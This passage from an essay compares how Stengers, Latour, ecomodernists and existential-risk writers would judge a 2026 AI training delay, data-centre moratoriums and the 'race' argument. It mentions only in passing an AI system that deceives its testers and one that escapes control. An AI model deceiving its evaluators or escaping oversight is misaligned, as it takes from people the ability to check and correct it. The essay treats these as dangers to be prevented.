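Schuster's own proposals do little to reduce the danger. In CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, he recommends consent, reciprocity, critique and sharing, along with renewable energy and more bicycles. He writes that people who have the time to take part and are not exhausted "will make the world safer". That may be true, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to change in an AI system that deceives its testers.

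The complaint is only partly fair. A critic can show that an estimate has no support without supplying a better one. Some critics also made practical proposals, such as rules requiring companies to document their training data, although these were meant for other harms. Asking an AI company what Stengers's citizen panels asked about the monitoring of GM crops doesn't require a theory of Gaia. Consent is also less vague than it sounds, since Ord too came to judge superintelligence partly by how many people want it.

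Once AI safety researchers began to ask for laws, they also had less excuse for ignoring Stengers and Latour. While they worked on technical methods, they could leave persuading the public to others. But campaigners for regulation have to persuade people who know about a danger and carry on as before, a problem Stengers and Latour were working on before ChatGPT existed.

### Cambridge and Heidelberg

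Several of the exceptions came from Cambridge. Kemp worked at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he and Cremer criticised the field and when he led the work on *Climate Endgame*. A 2024 anthology of the field reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper as its second chapter, so newcomers now meet the criticism early. Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, who invited Schuster and Woods onto The Good Robot, have both worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Hecker lists among the existential-risk institutes.

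Hecker wrote his thesis in Cambridge's politics department. He draws on Arendt, Anders and Martin Heidegger, and his last chapter is about AI. He thinks political theorists would gain from the exchange too, by seeing why their old debates matter again. Anders is a promising place to start, because Latour and Dupuy both use him.

The University of Heidelberg has had a centre for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies, CAPAS, since 2021. CAPAS published Schuster's essay, which is more generous to Bostrom than the podcast was. Schuster writes that Bostrom "certainly has been right" to call for urgent study of these dangers, but objects to his narrow terms and lack of self-criticism. The German research ministry funds CAPAS and also helped fund Hecker's doctorate.

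The exceptions support the institutional explanation over the one about styles of proof. People with very different ideas of evidence read one another when they worked in the same city or had funding that did not depend on one side's approval. This evidence is limited, though, because Bostrom and Rayner were also neighbours in Oxford, and proximity was not enough there. At Cambridge and Heidelberg, humanities scholars read Bostrom closely enough to argue with him, but there are few signs that AI safety researchers read Stengers or Danowski and Viveiros de Castro.

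## Pauses and data-centre moratoriums as each framing judges them

Researchers in the two fields seldom read one another, but by late 2026 environmental groups and AI-safety campaigners were asking the United States Congress for some of the same laws. Both groups were reacting to the same events. In November a leading AI company put off training its next model. Over the previous year dozens of American cities and counties, and then New York State, had stopped approving new data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on.

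### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would begin pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

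Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers who keep experimenting can start the later run with better methods.

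Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Lifland expected this to have more effect, provided the company kept it up as progress accelerated. By Lifland's estimate, it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that making researchers wait to use new models slows AI more than starting one training run late.

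### The campaign against data centres

The International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. They use about 1.5 per cent of electricity worldwide. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, and projected between 325 and 580 for 2028. The agency estimated that generating power for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide, so far only about half a per cent of fossil emissions.

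The demand is concentrated in a few places. By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. If they ran all year, they would use about 105 terawatt-hours, more than two-thirds of what the state uses now. Developers often request more connections than they build, so the real increase will be smaller.

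The American environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a full national moratorium in October 2025. More than 230 organisations had joined it by December, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), which put the electricity demand at 300 terawatt-hours a year. That is far above the laboratory's estimate for 2023 and a little below its range for 2028. The groups' letter to Congress complained of damage to the climate, water supplies and local economies, and added that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A second letter in June 2026 had more than 520 signatories, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth (Food & Water Watch, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes a climate movement reinvigorated by these local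 fights while climate policy stalled.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave extinction as a further ground for a moratorium when they introduced a bill in March 2026. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. These would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead without the consent of the communities affected. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". One forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero"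 chance of passing.

States and towns went further than Congress. Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt one project, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It stops state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 40,000 American homes, while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expected the study to take about a year but set no deadline, and she exempted data centres used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). Dalban's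 *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that a state bill with stringent rules was on its way to her desk by early December.

Most of the action was local. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by November 2026 voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and had chosen tighter control in 46 of them. A week after the midterm elections, Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one. Memphis rejected an 18-month pause on a tied vote, then passed a 135-day one.

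### Allies who disagree about the danger

The two groups of campaigners both cooperated and quarrelled. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a march of about 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, the country's largest AI-safety protest until then. The organisers were delighted to have Sanders on their side, but Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, said the senator's remarks about human survival had alienated some people on the labour left. After a joint protest in Britain, a programmer who feared extinction complained that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and the mood was generally hostile to big technology companies. In a North Carolina primary, Sanders and a fund led by an AI-safety advocate backed opposing candidates.

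Campaigners also disagreed about water use, which news reports describe as the most common reason for local opposition. Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with farms and factories, and some AI-safety advocates were reluctant to repeat a complaint they considered exaggerated. A large data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town.

AI-safety organisations did little to build the alliance. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost none of the major ones had worked on coalitions or activism, and that PauseAI was for a long time the only exception its author knew of. Environmentalists did more. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a petition by the clean-water campaign group Food & Water Watch, supports another Sanders bill, which would forbid superintelligence and pause advanced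 AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. The petition attributes to top AI scientists a "greater-than-10 % chance" of AI wiping out humanity, which is the kind of figure Ord uses. Its model letter to Congress relies on a post by one Anthropic researcher.

*Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, argues that the industry's leaders are self-interested but probably right that their technology is dangerous. This is a better response than the usual criticism, which treats every corporate warning as advertising. Politicians were more cautious. When Axios asked about halting AI itself for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment on the rest.

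### The four framings compared

| | Stengers | Latour | Ecomodernism | Existential-risk studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | People's ability to respond without barbarism | The conditions that people and other living things depend on | Human welfare and wild nature | Humanity's survival and long-term potential |
| What counts as evidence | Climate science, and what affected people learn by asking questions | Measurements from many places that support one another | Trends in land use, energy and emissions | Probability estimates, forecasts and arguments about mechanisms |
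| When it happens | Now, with no "afterwards" | Now, and people may already have lost the decisive battle | Later, if better technology comes too late | Mostly within this century |
| Who is responsible | Companies, and the governments that protect their right not to pay attention | The rich, and those who deny that they depend on the Earth | Nobody in particular, since poverty and dirty technology do the damage | Those who build dangerous technology or fail to govern it |
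| Who may speak for the threat | Affected people as well as scientists | Rival spokespeople, including some for forests and oceans | Scientists, engineers and governments | Specialists and forecasters |
| What to do | Start small, watch closely and keep the power to refuse | Declare interests and conflicts, then negotiate | Develop cleaner technology with public support | Put effort where it lowers the total risk most |

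The last column leaves out the most disagreement, since Cremer and Kemp belong to the field but reject much of what the column contains. In the works discussed here, only followers of that column's framing commented on Anthropic's delay. The judgements below for Stengers, Latour and the ecomodernists are inferences from what they wrote about other matters.

### Judging the delay

Stengers held that capitalism cannot hesitate, because it punishes any company that does. Anthropic seems to be a counterexample. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, eleven days after raising $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, the company paused training. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic lost only a few days' progress, which hardly tests her claim. She would probably object more that the company chose the length of the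 delay and will judge for itself whether the work is good enough for training to resume, whereas the citizens who questioned experts about GM crops wanted the seller to pay for monitoring but not run it.

Latour wanted each side in a conflict to say whom it opposes, what it depends on and whom it will sacrifice. Amodei identifies his opponents as authoritarian states, which he says must not build AI first. But his announcement is about models and rules, and Latour would have asked about the mines, power stations and rivers that Anthropic depends on for training.

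An ecomodernist could welcome the delay, as they would if a reactor builder postponed start-up to check the cooling system. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* accepts regulation of hazards, so Amodei's proposal for compulsory government testing would fit it too. A halt of many years would be harder to accept because it would delay any medicines and cleaner technologies that AI might produce.

Existential-risk writers mostly thought the delay was too short. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström himself wants the driver to stop. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while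 the United States seeks an agreement with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his colleagues had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

Expected-value reasoning makes even a short delay look valuable. If, for illustration, every year of delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.007 points, saving roughly 550,000 expected lives among people now alive. Few charities could match that, so the calculation supports taking the six weeks. But the danger would be almost exactly as large as before, so the calculation gives no reason to be satisfied with that delay.

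### Judging the moratoriums

Stengers would liken what happened in Howell Township, Michigan, to the refusal of GM crops. The township's planning commission usually had an audience of about three. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to oppose a data centre, more than a hundred spoke, and the meeting lasted until after two in the morning. The town declared a six-month pause, and the developer later withdrew.

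But almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, generally one of the weaker objections. A public that asks its own questions can still be wrong about which matter most. Refusal can also move the harm to someone else. After opponents defeated a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, the developer proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. Stengers objects to solutions that abandon someone, so she would have reason to prefer a rule that covered both places.

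The moratoriums suit Latour best. He taught his readers to look for the land and water that a way of life depends on, wherever they are, and a data centre is a place where people can see AI using both. New York's study requires officials to consider the grid, the air and the water together. A negotiation like the one Latour staged at Nanterre would go further by giving a river its own delegation. This approach works less well for the danger that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that escaped control would threaten people everywhere, including in towns that had refused a data centre.

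Ecomodernists would probably oppose a general ban. They could argue that rich companies that need steady power are ideal customers for new reactors, and that half a per cent of fossil emissions is a poor reason to give up a useful technology. But developers can build a data centre much faster than a nuclear plant, and gas often supplies the power in the meantime. New York's approach might suit ecomodernists better than a permanent ban, since Hochul coupled the pause with a demand that developers help pay for grid upgrades.

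For someone mainly worried about extinction, a moratorium matters if it reduces the total computing power available for dangerous research. A local ban rarely does, because developers can build elsewhere. A national ban might, and Sanders's bill would also forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Lifland prefers a more direct limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would leave hospitals and schools free to use existing models.

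### "If we stop, others will build it"

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The argument, which may be true, has the form of what Stengers calls an infernal alternative, in which refusing seems to bring something worse.

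The description of AI development as a race is partly true. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI's work on improving itself. The race's supporters did not simply invent the description, since Lifland, who wants a pause, accepts part of it. He agrees that America's lead over China is far shorter than the years he thinks safety research needs. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

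Europe's refusal of GM crops is a poor guide to refusing superintelligence. Europe's fields stayed largely free of the crops even though other continents planted them, so the refusal protected the people who made it. Refusing to build superintelligence would protect nobody if someone else built an uncontrollable one. This danger also weakens the case for racing, because if any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it makes no difference who builds it first. The case for racing works only if the speaker's own system would be safer than a rival's, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

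Whether a race is inevitable also depends on what the racers want. Suppose two companies each value stopping together at 4, racing while the other stops at 3, racing together at 2 and stopping alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Stopping is better once *q* exceeds two-thirds, so a trustworthy agreement could end the race. If racing while the other stops is instead worth 5, racing is worth 3*q* + 2, which is more than 4*q* at any probability, and only an outside authority that punishes racing can end the race.

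In public, the companies describe the first situation. Sanders's bill quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and records a similar statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a statement from OpenAI that the world may at some point need to slow AI's progress. If the companies mean what they say, each races because it expects the others to. The forecast of a race is then a fixed point in Dupuy's sense, because companies that believe it make it come true.

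Companies can easily say they regret the race, so their actions would be better evidence. A company that regrets the race would name the conditions under which it would stop, let outsiders check whether it had stopped, and support a binding law even if the law hurt its business. One that profits from the race would instead describe it as inevitable and lobby against anything that might end it. Anthropic has done some of what a regretful company would do, since it wants Congress to bind the whole industry and has let in outside evaluators. But Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", so his company helped to create the pressure it describes. He would not want a pause even if one were feasible, because he values AI's benefits and believes that people can build it safely.

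The race argument is therefore strongest when one company uses it to explain why it will not stop alone for long. It is much weaker when used by a powerful government, which can bind every company in its territory, limit chip exports and negotiate with its rivals. The AI Futures Project's blog quotes the view that Washington could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that once a state treats a contest as a matter of national security, it tends to override even strong domestic objections. At that point the race may become an infernal alternative, even if it was real at first.

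### Bodies that speak for a danger

Governments negotiating over a danger need an account of it that their rivals will also accept. The IPCC, founded in 1988, provides one for climate change. It assesses published research, and its 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. This is slow, and critics say it makes the wording too cautious, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later.

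The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Countries nominate an advisory panel, but the experts who write the report decide its content, so they can publish every year and no government can soften a finding. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Both bodies avoid telling governments which policy to choose.

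The greater difference is in the evidence. Thousands of scientists who do not work for oil companies measure the climate and check their results against one another's. Much of the evidence about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that built them. The IPCC can attach a formal likelihood to many of its findings, while the first full AI report, in January 2025, said that experts disagreed widely about how likely people were to lose control of AI. Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators with the same access as employees. They would give the AI report more independent evidence, which would add more to its authority than government approval of its wording.

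Neither body gives a seat to people who live beside a data centre or on a flooding coast, and neither claims moral authority, as popes do. Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Francis's *Laudato si'* (2015) started instead from the Earth as a common home, but it had already connected the two subjects by listing information technology with nuclear energy and biotechnology among the powers that people had gained without any assurance that they would use them wisely. Latour welcomed *Laudato si'*, but he would probably have found less support for his own views in an encyclical about the human person.
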